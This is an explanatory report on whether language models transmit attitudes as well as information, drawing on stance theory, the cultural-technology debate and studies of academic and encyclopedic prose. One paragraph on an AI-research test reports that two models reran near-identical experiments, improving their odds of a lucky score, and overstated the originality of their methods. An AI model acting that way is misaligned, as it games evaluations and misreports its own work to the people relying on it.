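# Language models as cultural technologies: how writing and text-generating systems transmit stances as well as information

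## What is the claim, and what is a stance?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than a billion people using such programs every week. Most often they want help with writing, such as revising an email, drafting a report or cutting a long document down to a page. People write texts like these to get something done, and they usually judge them by whether the facts are right. This report calls them utilitarian writing.

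The claim is that practical writing, such as a manual, a notice or a summary, conveys not only facts but also an attitude to its subject, to the certainty of its claims and to its reader. Linguists call this attitude a stance. If they are right to find it even in practical prose, then programs that draft and rewrite such prose for huge numbers of people also affect which attitudes, values and positions spread through a culture. This claim goes further than one prominent version of the idea that language models are "cultural technologies", comparable to writing or print. *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* (Farrell, 2025) describes that version as treating culture chiefly as useful information about the world.

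### The stance triangle

Scholars have used the word "stance" for many things, along with near-synonyms such as evaluation, appraisal and subjectivity. Palander-Collin (2008) calls defining stance "a messy endeavour" in a review of *Stancetaking in Discourse* (2007), edited by Robert Englebretson. That book contains John Du Bois's "stance triangle", the account that many later researchers have adopted.

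Du Bois argued that evaluating things, positioning oneself and agreeing with others are three aspects of a single act, though earlier studies had often treated them as separate types of stance. *Doxastic Modality as a Means of Stance Taking in Colloquial Sinhala* (Zubair, 2008) quotes his informal version: "I evaluate something, and thereby position myself, and thereby align with you." His formal definition adds that stance is "a public act by a social actor", performed in dialogue by overt means of communication, and that it can concern anything that matters in the speakers' society or culture. Du Bois represents stance as a triangle, with the speaker, the other person and the object they are both concerned with at its corners.

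Take a sentence from the release notes of a piece of software: "Unfortunately, the update removes the export button."

- The writer evaluates an object. The object is the removal of the button, and the evaluation is that it is a loss.
- The writer takes a position, as someone who regrets the change and who is sure of it (there is no "may" or "apparently").
- The writer aligns with somebody, here the readers who used the button and will miss it.

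If the writer replaces "Unfortunately" with "At last", the fact stays the same, but the writer now sides with readers who found the button a nuisance. A writer who drops the opening and says only "The update removes the export button" still takes a stance, because they express full certainty, treat the change as routine, and assume the reader needs notice of it but no sympathy. Takanashi, following the anthropologist Alexandra Jaffe, writes in the handbook article *Stance* that taking a neutral stance is also a way of taking a stance.

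Du Bois and Kärkkäinen (2012), in *Taking a stance on emotion*, treat alignment as a continuous quantity. People in conversation monitor how far apart their stances are, adjust the distance, and often keep it strategically vague. Alignment also takes two people, which matters when the theory is applied to writing. Zubair analysed conversations that three young men who worked together in Kandy, Sri Lanka, had recorded for the study. One of them, looking at a photograph, asks whether his friend's brother is wearing a pink shirt, using a Sinhala verb form that marks the event as contrary to what he would expect. That line alone makes his evaluation plain, but only the friend's reply, a laugh and the answer that he had said the same thing, shows that he shares it. The reader of a manual or an email may never answer, or may answer where no researcher can see it. A written text therefore contains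 an evaluation and something like an invitation to share it, but whether readers accept the invitation has to be established separately.

Most of this theory came from the study of conversation, but linguists have also applied it to writing. *Well-prefaced constructed dialogue as a marker of stance in online abortion discourse*, for instance, describes how writers in editorials, in blogs, and on Twitter and Reddit put the word "well" before an opponent's imagined speech to signal disagreement. Stances are expected in openly argumentative prose like this, so practical prose is a harder case.

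Stance can be hard to locate in a text. Some words and phrases show it openly, and researchers can count these stance markers: hedges ("may"), boosters ("clearly"), attitude markers ("unfortunately") and self-mentions ("I"). But Palander-Collin points out that stance does not reside in single markers, and she describes a chapter by Susan Hunston which argues that evaluation builds up across whole phrases. Stance can also show in very small grammatical choices. In *Integrating qualitative and quantitative analyses of stance*, Gadanidis, Kiss and colleagues (2021) looked at 722 places in recorded speech where the speaker could either say "that" or leave it out ("I'm sure that they'll love that" or "I'm sure they'll love that"). The choice correlated with the speaker's stance and with grammatical factors, but not with the speakers' social characteristics. The study is small, with eight speakers,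 seven of whom were the authors interpreting their own conversations. Still, if even the use of "that" can vary with stance, a count of hedges and boosters will miss some of the stance in a text.

Gadanidis and colleagues also cite the linguistic anthropologist Elinor Ochs's distinction between affective and epistemic stance, which is useful for describing practical text. Affective stance is a mood, feeling or attitude towards something. Epistemic stance concerns knowledge and belief, including how sure the speaker is and on what basis. An instruction manual may have hardly any affective stance but a very strong epistemic one.

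### Stance, information, tone and bias

Information here means what a text presents as being the case, as distinct from the attitude that comes with it. In *Multimodal stance-taking in interaction*, Andries, Meissl and colleagues (2023) describe the ability to represent things and express a viewpoint on them at the same time as a key property of language. We can separate the two in the release note by keeping the removal of the button fixed and varying the rest.

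Claims and stances are harder to separate in real documents. "The valve may leak" and "the valve leaks" differ in epistemic stance, but they also differ in what they claim about the valve. Writers can also convey a stance through the facts they choose to include. An accident report that mentions the driver's speed but leaves out the broken street light can imply that the driver was at fault, even if every sentence is true.

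Research on AI rewriting has the same problem. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 880,000 texts and found that models which polish a text keep its core content but make writing styles more alike. The variance in the complexity of the writing fell by 21 to 50 per cent. Abdulhai and colleagues, however, found that models changed the meaning of essays significantly even when told to correct only the grammar. The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Part of the evidence from Abdulhai and colleagues comes from sentence embeddings, numerical summaries of a passage that software uses to compare texts, and an embedding can change with a passage's wording as well as with its claims. Neither embeddings nor measures of complexity measure stance directly. To identify stance, somebody has to ask what the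 text evaluates, how firmly, and whose side it takes.

Tone is the manner in which a text is written, such as warm, formal or brisk. Two letters to a planning office can be equally courteous while one supports the new building and the other opposes it. Tone overlaps with stance at one corner of the triangle, since warmth or coldness is an attitude to the reader. But a finding that models write formally or cheerfully does not show that they favour any position.

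Political bias is one kind of stance, directed at a party, a policy or a contested public question. Issue bias here means that a model consistently tends to express the same stance on an issue (for, neutral or against). Most stances in everyday writing have nothing to do with left and right. A model that helps with a letter to a landlord has to make the complaint sound reasonable or petty, and one that summarises a medical leaflet has to make a side effect sound routine or alarming, but a test for political bias would detect neither stance.

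Another difficulty with the word "bias" is that it means deviation from a standard that often goes unstated, as Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Bias to Positionality*. A law or a benchmark can supply the standard for a system that approves loans, but nothing supplies one for a model that drafts a speech. They cite a review of 189 papers on bias in AI and language models, 82 per cent of which gave no working definition of bias. They prefer the word "positionality", meaning the particular place from which something is said. They count a neutral register as a position too, but deny that having a position makes a model a person.

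If neutrality counts as a stance, then every possible sentence has one, so the claim that practical writing has a stance cannot be false and is uninformative. To be worth testing, the claim has to be that the same information could have been written with a different stance, and that the difference is one that readers can notice or that can affect what they think and do.

### How a language model is made and used

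A company makes a language model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the program works through a very large collection of text and repeatedly predicts the next piece, a word or part of a word, by giving every candidate a probability. A training procedure compares each prediction with the piece that actually follows and adjusts the program's internal numbers slightly to make that piece more probable. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any text in the manner of similar texts. The procedure does not separate facts from attitudes, so the model learns "we regret any inconvenience" in the same way it learns the date of a battle. The second stage, post-training, turns a program that continues text into one that answers requests. People write example answers for it to imitate, raters choose the better of two responses, and companies write rules for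 its conduct, such as the document that the AI company Anthropic calls Claude's constitution. Further training makes the preferred kind of answer more probable. Murray-Rust and colleagues stress that this stage depends on somebody's idea of a good answer.

A finished model's internal numbers normally stay fixed during use, while the text it has to continue varies. That text usually begins with a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model before the user's first message. These instructions may cover the model's identity, values and style of communication, and according to Murray-Rust and colleagues, companies generally don't make them public. The conversation follows, including the user's request, any document the user has pasted in, and earlier messages from both sides. The model predicts the next piece of text, adds it, and repeats until the answer is complete.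 The draft's stance can therefore come partly from the pretraining collection, post-training, the system prompt and the user, who may have typed "make it firmer".

### Four links

Put as a chain, the claim has four links.

1. Utilitarian writing carries a stance.
2. Text that a model generates carries one too.
3. People who write with that text, or read it, take up its stance.
4. Positions therefore circulate differently from how they would if people wrote without models.

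Each of these claims could be true or false independently of the others, and they need different kinds of evidence. Linguists can test the claim about utilitarian writing by reading and counting examples. It might hold for reports and emails but barely apply to a parts list. If it were entirely false, models could still influence people through essays and advice, but the view would lose its distinctive part, which concerns manuals and notices.

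Whether generated text can carry a stance is partly a philosophical question. Du Bois's definition requires a social actor, and a language model may not be one. If it isn't, the stance might belong to the person who sends the email or to the company that trained the model, or there may only be text that readers treat as if somebody meant it. Murray-Rust and colleagues build their argument on this last possibility. Whether a model's output leans the same way often enough to matter is an empirical question.

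Uptake can mean expressing a stance in writing or holding it, and a person can do the first without the second. In the user study by Abdulhai and colleagues, extensive use of a model led to a rise of nearly 70 per cent in essays that stayed neutral on the question the writers had to answer. Finding out whether the writers' own views also became more neutral requires a separate measurement, ideally in an experiment that randomly assigns people to write with or without a model.

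Circulation is the hardest to study, because it concerns whole populations over years and there is no second society without language models for comparison. It does not depend on writers changing their minds. If a million people send messages expressing an attitude they do not share, their readers still encounter that attitude. Uptake does not guarantee circulation either. Different models and instructions might push in opposite directions and largely cancel out, or a model might supply the stance its users would have taken anyway. In July 2026 Christian Daily International's *AI editing tools could shift public opinion by quietly rewriting users' words* described a study from Oxford and Potsdam whose researchers warn of a cumulative effect on public opinion. Small edits can accumulate this way only if they push in the same direction across many writers.

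## Why call a language model a cultural technology rather than an agent?

Some researchers argue that the right comparison for a language model is with inventions like print and broadcasting, which let a few sources supply wording to a great many people. The more familiar comparison is with an agent, meaning something that perceives the world, acts on it and pursues goals. The choice of comparison affects where one looks for stances. Someone who sees a model as something like a printing press or a library would ask whose attitudes it passes on and which ones get lost, rather than what the model itself wants.

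Every technology is cultural in the weak sense that people teach it to one another. In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, reserves the term for technologies that change the teaching itself. A person's knowledge has to take some outward form, such as speech, a diagram or a demonstration, before anyone else can learn it. Writing, printing and sound recording each changed that step. Shalizi includes language models among these technologies, as a new way of retrieving information. He thinks fearing that they will grow into uncontrollable minds makes about as much sense as fearing card catalogues.

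### Children, teapots and models

The comparison owes most to Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) set it out in the preprint *Imitation versus Innovation*, which a journal published later that year as "Transmission versus truth, imitation versus innovation". A child can copy what other people already know or discover something new by experimenting. Discovery means solving an inverse problem, which is working backwards from data to the structure of the world that produced them. Language models train on what people wrote after solving such problems. Yiu and colleagues concluded that models should be good at passing on discoveries and bad at making them.

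Researchers tested imitation and innovation in 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five language models, using descriptions of everyday objects. The imitation task asked which objects go together. A compass, for instance, goes with a ruler rather than a teapot. The innovation task asked participants to choose an object for drawing a circle without a compass. The options were a ruler, a teapot with a round bottom and a stove, and the right answer was the teapot, because one can trace around it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation* gives the results.

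| | Imitation: correct answers | Innovation: correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 88% | 85% |
| Adults | 84% | 95% |
| Five language models | 59% to 83% | 8% to 75% |

On the innovation task, the weakest model did much worse than random choice among three objects, which suggests that it kept choosing the object that usually accompanies a compass. The best model came within ten points of the children. All five models date from 2023 or earlier. If the technology itself set the limit, we would expect them to fail to a similar degree, but they did not. The task also involves recognising a good idea among three, which is easier than coming up with one.

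Yiu and colleagues also drew on experiments with a machine that lights up when someone places certain objects on it. Young children worked out the rule by trying things, while the language models of the time failed to infer it from written descriptions of the trials. This task is closer to real discovery and better illustrates what the psychologists had in mind, which was learning about causes by intervening.

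### Prices, grain and other lossy summaries

In March 2025, *Science* published *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), which makes the argument by combining Gopnik's psychology with ideas from political science and economics. Gopnik wrote it with Shalizi, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the sociologist James Evans. The paper compares models with writing and print, which give people access to what others have found out, and with markets and bureaucracies, which reorganise that knowledge so that millions of strangers can coordinate.

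The price of flour shows how a market does this. A baker who sees it rise can use less flour without knowing whether a drought or a rail strike caused the increase. The price compresses a huge number of facts into one figure. It is also lossy, meaning that it leaves out information, so nobody can reconstruct the original facts from it. Market prices may leave out the harm from carbon emissions unless a government adds a tax. Farrell and colleagues recall that before the 2008 financial crisis, central banks steered by a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where instability was building.

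On this view, a language model is a lossy summary of its training text that people can use, for example, to turn ornate prose into plain language or to answer a question that no document in the collection answers directly. Shalizi explains that some of the loss occurs because no collection contains every possible request, so a model has to treat new contexts as similar to ones in its training text and ignore some of the differences. Training also rewards good performance on average, so models tend to do best on what is common in the collection and worst on what is rare or new.

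A summary can favour one group over another even when it looks purely technical. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi 2026, Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University) gives an example from nineteenth-century Chicago. To trade grain nationally, merchants needed a few broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect every load. Grain elevator owners, who bought and stored farmers' grain, could then mix just enough good grain into a poor batch to raise its grade. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to say how, because the elevator owners were exploiting the grading categories themselves.

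Farrell and Shalizi expect models to have blind spots of their own. An agency that uses a model to summarise thousands of public comments will probably learn what most people complained about, but may miss the one letter that describes a problem nobody had thought of. Attitudes could be lost in the same way. If most of the letter writers are irritated and a few are frightened, a summary might mention only the irritation. This point about attitudes goes beyond Farrell and Shalizi's argument, which concerns lost information. Their paper is conceptual and does not measure either kind of loss.

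### Tradition by machine

Shalizi's own essay starts from the statistics of pretraining. The usual score for a prediction is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to whatever actually came next, and training raises the average score. Suppose that in some collection the words "we regret" lead on to "any inconvenience" 70 per cent of the time and to something else 30 per cent of the time. If the model gives "any inconvenience" a probability of *q*, its average score is

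0.7 log *q* + 0.3 log(1 − *q*)

and this is highest when *q* is 0.7. A model that put all its weight on the commonest phrase would score far worse. Pretraining therefore pushes a model towards reproducing the whole mixture of phrasings that people use, in roughly the proportions in which they use them. A prompt narrows the mixture to the kind of text that tends to follow such a prompt. Post-training then changes the proportions on purpose, as Shalizi points out in a footnote.

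Much of what people write consists of formulas, templates, conventions and stereotypes, and he thinks this is mostly a good thing. Scientific papers in a given field look alike because readers want to find the reagents or the algorithm quickly. Formulas save effort once both writer and reader have learned them, which people usually do by reading a great deal and practicing.

Shalizi borrows the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence and intellect. Intelligence belongs to one person and dies with that person, while intellect is intelligence that a community has stored and can hand down. Inventing the alphabet took intelligence, but millions of people who could never have invented it learn it easily. On this account, a language model offers intellect. Someone who asks it for a job application letter is dealing indirectly with the people who wrote hundreds or thousands of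 earlier letters, and with those who rated the model's answers during post-training. Shalizi (2026) summarizes this argument in five steps in *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, a set of slides for a March 2026 workshop, and ends by calling generative AI "mechanized/prosthetic tradition".

The account fits cover letters very well, but it is a weaker argument than it may seem against models producing something new. In Barzun's own example, the letters of the alphabet have fixed shapes and a fixed order, yet people can combine them without limit. Similarly, a system that has learned nearly all the formulas might combine some of them in a way nobody has tried.

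### Useful information, or attitudes too?

In his August 2025 essay, *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, Farrell sorts the people who use the phrase into four groups. "Gopnikism" is the position described so far and the one Farrell says he is closest to. Interactionists ask how human minds interpret what models produce. Structuralists treat language as a system that can generate meaning without anyone's intentions, and role-play accounts describe a model as having a stock of characters it can voice.

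Gopnikists stress information because of how they think culture evolved. As Farrell describes it, people explore their surroundings, learn what helps them survive and reach their goals, and pass it on. He grants that culture contains more than this but doesn't think the rest matters much for the questions his school asks.

The *Science* article is less strict on this point. Farrell and colleagues write that people create new "beliefs and values", that cultural and social technologies transmit and organise them, and that a price or an election result summarises values and preferences along with knowledge. They do not explain how a value gets from one person to another in a letter or a summary. The view about stances is an attempt to explain this.

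Farrell and Shalizi come closer to describing how models transmit stances when they discuss organisational ritual, such as a department's boilerplate about how its work serves the whole organisation's goals. They think models are extremely well suited to writing this. They also imagine officials using a model as an "ideological oracle" that could explain in detail how China's "dual circulation" economic strategy applies to makers of ball bearings, even if no senior official had ever written about ball bearings. Text like this may contain some guidance, but much of its purpose is to show that the writer has the approved attitude.

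"We regret any inconvenience" is the kind of formula Shalizi has in mind. It conveys almost no information, but it expresses regret, plays down the harm by calling it an inconvenience, and leaves open whether there was any. If many formulas of practical prose are like this, a machine that has learned them has also learned ready-made stances.

One reassuring part of the thesis does not carry over from facts to attitudes. Farrell suggests that the knowledge that survives in a culture is probably somewhat helpful on average, though errors can persist. This makes sense for facts, because a wrong dose in a medical leaflet makes patients ill and somebody may trace the cause. Attitudes are not tested so regularly. If a leaflet makes a side effect sound trivial, other companies may copy its wording for years, and no single event will show them that the tone was wrong.

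### Agents and discoveries

Supporters often state the thesis in a strong form. Eunice Yiu told the Association for Psychological Science that models "cannot expand, create, change, abandon, evaluate, and improve on conventional wisdom" as a young human can. Big Think's *Young children trounce large language models in a simple problem-solving task* gave the example of a world where only birds flew, in which a model asked for a flying machine would never come up with an aeroplane. Shalizi denies that models reason or plan at all. He argues that telling one to be an agent only makes it produce the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent.

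The claim that models cannot innovate has turned out to be false. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released an AI-written proof of the VP ≠ VNP conjecture, which had been open since the late 1970s, and OpenAI released another later the same day. The conjecture concerns two ways of computing a single number from a square table of numbers. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger tables both are long sums of products that still differ only in the minus signs. A computer can find the determinant of an *n*-by-*n* table with a number of additions and multiplications that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. The conjecture was that no method could do the same for the permanent.

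Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs at least about 2 to the power (log *n*)^(4/3) operations, up to a constant factor in the exponent. No fixed power *n*^*c* is enough, because *n*^*c* equals 2 to the power *c* log *n*, and (log *n*)^(4/3) eventually overtakes *c* log *n* however large *c* is. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), ranks this as the field's most important result of the year so far. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every logical step.

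In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) gives his first impression that both proofs seem to carry out a difficult kind of compression and then finish with diagonalisation, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book". An inherited technique thus formed part of a result that no human had reached, and human mathematicians also tend to build on inherited techniques. Aaronson mentions another discovery from the same day that solved a problem open for decades, a faster method for finding the set of links with the least total length that connects all the points of a network. The three researchers who reported it write that AI generated the main ideas with minimal intellectual help from them, and that they then checked and simplified the work.

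Mathematics is a favourable case for models because a proof can be checked without experiments on the physical world. Gopnik had told Big Think that AI systems would need "embodied active, curious intervention and experimentation on the real world" to innovate. That was too strong as a general condition, but it may still hold for the sort of discovery the children made with the machine, where you have to act on something to learn what causes what.

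Recent evidence also suggests that models innovate unevenly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by the research group Epoch AI. The group gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 3,000 hours each on specialised chips, cut them off from the internet, and told them to invent a better post-training technique. It compared their results with a technique from a recent human paper that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human technique's gain, but its method slowed training, and correcting for this reduced the figure to 15 per cent. Even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

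Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which made it more likely that one would score better by chance, and both described their methods as more original than they were. This looks a good deal like mechanised tradition. The write-ups had the form of a research paper, including the usual confident stance on novelty, without the discovery that would justify it.

The test covered a single task, and its write-up notes that progress has been exceptionally fast. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper during training did not fully match it either, so models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* distinguishes open-ended research from tasks where success is easy to verify. That distinction explains part of the contrast with the proofs. The Epoch task did have a numerical score,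 but luck could raise it, whereas Lean rejects a false proof however many times the model is rerun.

The thesis's supporters had restated parts of it earlier in the year. In May Farrell and Shalizi still held that statistical models handle anything genuinely new badly, and in July Gopnik (2026), in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, again set out what AI lacks compared with children. Both pieces came before the November proofs. In October Farrell published a guest essay by his colleague Filipe Campante on his newsletter and promised to say more on related topics with a co-author. Campante (2026), in *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less*, accepts that models solve extremely hard problems and argues that people who can understand the solutions may become more valuable. He is responding to the fear that experts will become useless, and his argument does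 not defend the claim that models only imitate.

In their *Science* article, Farrell and colleagues wrote only that one should not view large models "primarily" as agents, and they accepted that nothing in principle prevents an artificial system from having the abilities they reserve for people and animals. They also said that larger versions of current designs would not gain those abilities, a claim that now looks much harder to defend.

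The claim that language models transmit stances does not depend on whether they are agents. A schoolteacher can have original ideas and pursue goals, and is also one of the main channels through which a society passes on its attitudes. Being an agent and transmitting culture are compatible, so the "rather than" in the question is misleading. The model that helped with the network problem can also draft a letter to a tenant, and whether that letter sounds sympathetic or cold has nothing to do with whether the model can discover an algorithm.

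Innovation makes stances harder to trace. If models only recombined what people had written, every attitude in a draft would have human precedents, and someone with access to the model and its training text could look for them. A model that can produce new ideas might also produce attitudes that few people have expressed. Agents raise a separate difficulty, since a model that sends messages during a long task may send some that no person has read, so nobody has had the chance to reject their stance. A library is a poor comparison for that case, but a much better one when a person asks for a notice or a report, reads it and sends it, provided that the formulas of such writing carry stances.

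## Does utilitarian writing carry a stance?

Many people would say that a good manual or report should contain only information, because someone who needs to change a fuse has no use for the writer's attitude. The psychologist David Olson gave this view a theoretical basis in an influential 1977 article. He argued that writing had developed over centuries towards texts that express their meaning fully and unambiguously in words and grammar, and that schools should lead children the same way. His main historical example was natural science in seventeenth-century England, where the writer's task became to state a meaning so explicitly that it relied on no unstated premises or personal interpretations.

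In conversation, if a guest says that it is cold in here, the host takes this as a request and closes the window. *What is Said and What is Meant in Speech and Writing* (1982) tested the contrast between speech and writing experimentally, and argued that the speaker's intention comes first in ordinary talk, while the actual wording comes first in reading and writing. Olson later wrote in *David Olson (Inducted 2000)*, a statement for the Reading Hall of Fame, that we read written sentences as if somebody had quoted them, and so we notice whether they are true or false more than whether they are promises, requests or assertions. This is a claim about emphasis, so a reader who attends mainly to truth can still notice that a letter is contemptuous.

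The best-known reply came from Brian Street, a literacy researcher at King's College London. Street (2003), in *What's "new" in New Literacy Studies?*, describes an "autonomous" model of literacy, in which reading and writing are neutral skills that improve people's thinking and prospects wherever they learn them. He argues that this model disguises its own cultural assumptions. In his alternative "ideological" model, people always read and write as part of some social practice, such as a classroom or a job market, and learn its ideas about knowledge and identity along with the skill. For example, anyone filling in a tax form has to accept, at least while doing so, its categories of household and dependant and the role of someone who must account for themselves.

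Street also answered Deborah Brandt and Katie Clinton, who accepted that literacy is social but thought his school exaggerated the power of local settings, since people seldom invent the forms of writing they use. Street agreed that these forms usually come from elsewhere but denied that this makes them neutral. He added that people adapt the forms they receive, as villagers in New Guinea did with the writing practices that missionaries brought. Both points apply to a standard letter. Head office chose the wording and the clerk only sends it, but the customer may interpret it in a way neither expected.

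Street's argument shows that practical writing has social origins, but not that a given sentence displays an attitude. A parts list can belong to the culture of the repair trade without expressing an attitude toward the parts. Determining whether a text expresses an attitude requires examining its sentences.

### Counting stance in research articles

Linguists who studied evaluation at first concentrated on journalism and politics, where it is easy to find. In *Stance and engagement* (2005), Ken Hyland turned to research articles, which have a reputation for being impersonal. He collected 240 articles, totaling 1.4 million words, by taking three from each of ten leading journals in each of eight disciplines. He searched them for 320 words and phrases that might mark a relationship between writer and reader, and checked that each hit did. He also interviewed experienced researchers in these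 fields about their own and other people's writing.

Hyland explains what each of the four kinds of stance marker does. A hedge withholds full commitment to a claim. In one biology paper, the results "suggest" that rapid freezing in the laboratory "may" cause blockages in plants, and Hyland argues that such words also leave colleagues room to disagree. A booster expresses certainty and narrows that room. An attitude marker conveys a reaction other than a degree of belief, as when mechanical engineers call two quantities "rather important". The writer assumes that readers share the reaction, which makes it awkward to dispute. A self-mention lets writers claim a contribution as their own.

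Writers often combine stance markers. James Watson and Francis Crick began their 1953 report on the structure of DNA with "We wish to suggest a structure", which contains both a self-mention and a hedge. The table gives Hyland's counts per 1,000 words for all eight disciplines combined and for three individually.

| | Typical words | All eight | Philosophy | Physics | Mechanical engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
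| Hedges | possible, might, perhaps | 14.5 | 18.5 | 9.6 | 8.2 |
| Attitude markers | unfortunately, remarkable, agree | 6.4 | 8.9 | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Boosters | clearly, obviously, demonstrate | 5.8 | 9.7 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Self-mentions | I, we, our | 4.2 | 5.7 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| All stance markers | | 30.9 | 42.8 | 25.0 | 19.8 |

Even the mechanical engineers in Hyland's study, who used the fewest stance markers, used about one every fifty words. Hyland compares his totals with the frequency of past-tense verbs in academic prose, which is 20 per 1,000 words according to a standard grammar. Stance markers in mechanical engineering are about as common.

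Hyland attributes the gap between disciplines to how much their readers already agree on. Engineers can rely on shared methods to establish a claim, while philosophers and sociologists have to do more of the persuading themselves. Physics fits this explanation only partly, because physicists mentioned themselves almost as often as philosophers did and used more boosters than sociologists did.

Hedges make up nearly half of the total, and many may simply report weak evidence accurately, but mechanical engineers still use 11.6 markers per 1,000 words when hedges are excluded. The interviews also suggest that writers partly choose how certain to appear. One sociologist described "building a façade of authority" and wanting to sound committed even when uncertain. A biologist gave the opposite advice, that people who commit firmly to a position may not get published.

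Hyland also finds a stance in the absence of "I" and "we" from scientific writing. Their absence directs attention to the phenomena, and he argues that it subtly conveys an empiricist ideology, the idea that the results would be the same whoever did the work. One biologist he interviewed held this view, saying that "it shouldn't really matter who did what". Hyland's inference is reasonable when writers can choose whether to use "I", but when a journal forbids it, its absence shows the journal's view of science and may show nothing about the author's.

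### Fifty years of changing habits

If subject matter dictated wording, we would expect a field's writing habits to change only when its subject matter did. *Change of attitude?* (Hyland and Jiang, 2016) compared 360 articles from 1965, 1985 and 2015, all from the same journals in four fields. Stance markers fell by only 6 per cent overall, from 324.3 to 304.9 per 10,000 words, but individual fields changed much more, and in opposite directions. Applied linguists cut back on all four kinds of marker, by between 26 and 38 per cent. Electrical engineers increased all four, and by 2015 they were using more stance markers than the applied linguists. Biologists mentioned themselves more than two and a half times as often as in 1965.

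Hyland and Jiang had not expected this. They suggest that scientists now make themselves visible because hiring and promotion panels reward individual credit, and that applied linguists may have moved towards more empirical studies. They describe some of these explanations as "rather fanciful". If applied linguists did move towards empirical studies, the content changed as well, so the figures do not prove that the wording could vary independently of the content.

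Hyland and Jiang later analysed the same articles with a longer list of expressions. Their paper *In this paper we suggest* reports that boosters fell by 21.8 per cent and attitude markers by 22.7 per cent between 1965 and 2015, while self-mentions rose by nearly half. In *Tracing Metadiscursive Stance over Time and Across Disciplines*, Babaii, Atai and Mohammadi (2016) examined another 240 articles, in anthropology, education, horticulture and zoology, and found fewer stance markers in 2010 than in 1990. They think scholars in these fields increasingly agree on what the facts are.

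Academic prose can contain fewer stance markers and still express a firmer stance. A sociologist who deletes "perhaps" from a sentence has removed a stance marker and now sounds surer. Hyland and Jiang think something like this has happened in applied linguistics and sociology, where writers increasingly state findings without commenting on how certain they are. The remaining boosters have also shifted from "I believe" towards "we find" and "we demonstrate", which makes the claims seem to rest on the data rather than the writer's opinion.

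However, a 1989 study by Douglas Biber and Edward Finegan, cited by Hyland and Jiang, sorted texts by 12 kinds of stance device and classed 75 per cent of the written academic ones as "faceless". Later work found that speech contains more stance marking than writing, even within universities. Olson was therefore right that writers can greatly reduce the visible attitude in a text. Hyland's counts show only that writers of research articles do not eliminate it.

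### Instructions and encyclopedias

Unlike manual writers, researchers have to win over sceptical colleagues when they write articles. But some sentences in Hyland's collection could have come from a manual, such as "Mount the specimen on the lower grip of the machine first". Hyland calls these directives and counts them as a way of engaging the reader, separate from stance. On Du Bois's broader definition they do express a stance, because an imperative presents the writer as entitled to instruct and the reader as willing to comply.

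People differ over how much this matters. An electrical engineer told Hyland that he didn't mind imperatives leading him through a paper if they saved him time. An applied linguist chose gentler imperatives for readers, so as not to "bang them over the head". Everyone expects imperatives in a manual, so an ordinary step probably expresses little beyond the usual arrangement in which the writer instructs and the reader follows. The attitude is easier to find in the optional words. "Simply detach the cover" implies that anyone can do it, which is unwelcome to a reader who is struggling to remove it.

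Encyclopedias are a better test because several of them describe the same subject. Wikipedia also has an explicit neutrality policy and a style manual that warns editors against "puffery". *Framing War Across Languages* (2026) compared war articles in 20 language editions of Wikipedia by scoring the power, agency and sentiment that the wording attributes to each side. For instance, "the army withdrew" gives agency to the army, while "the enemy drove the army out" gives it to the enemy.

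The language editions differed systematically in how they described wars their own communities had fought in, but largely agreed on other wars. The direction of the difference varied between languages, and merely being allied with one side did not produce it. This is useful evidence that encyclopedias carry stances, a claim that would have looked weak if every edition had described every war alike. However, the editions may also select different facts, so some of the divergence could be in information rather than stance.

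Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its language model Grok, in October 2025. It allows a closer comparison because it began largely as a reworking of Wikipedia. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that some passages were identical in both, while some articles had changed notably in content, framing and tone. In *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) tried to separate content from tone by extracting a network of who did what to whom from each article and measuring evaluative language in the opening sections. The networks were largely the same in both encyclopedias. The evaluative language was also broadly similar, but the amount of praise for people or attention to conflict differed on some topics. This comes close to being the same information with a different stance, although the networks leave out much of what the articles assert.

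Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, tested whether the two encyclopedias' articles on politicians were neutral. They took 1,394 politicians with an article in both and had four language models (Claude, Grok, Mistral and DeepSeek) rate each article from "strongly biased against" to "strongly biased in favour". Their definition of neutrality had eight parts, including avoiding judgemental language and not stating contested claims as facts. The models rated 39 per cent of Grokipedia's articles and 29.7 per cent of Wikipedia's as biased, mostly in the politician's favour. Grokipedia's articles were more favourable to the economic right, and Wikipedia's to social liberals.

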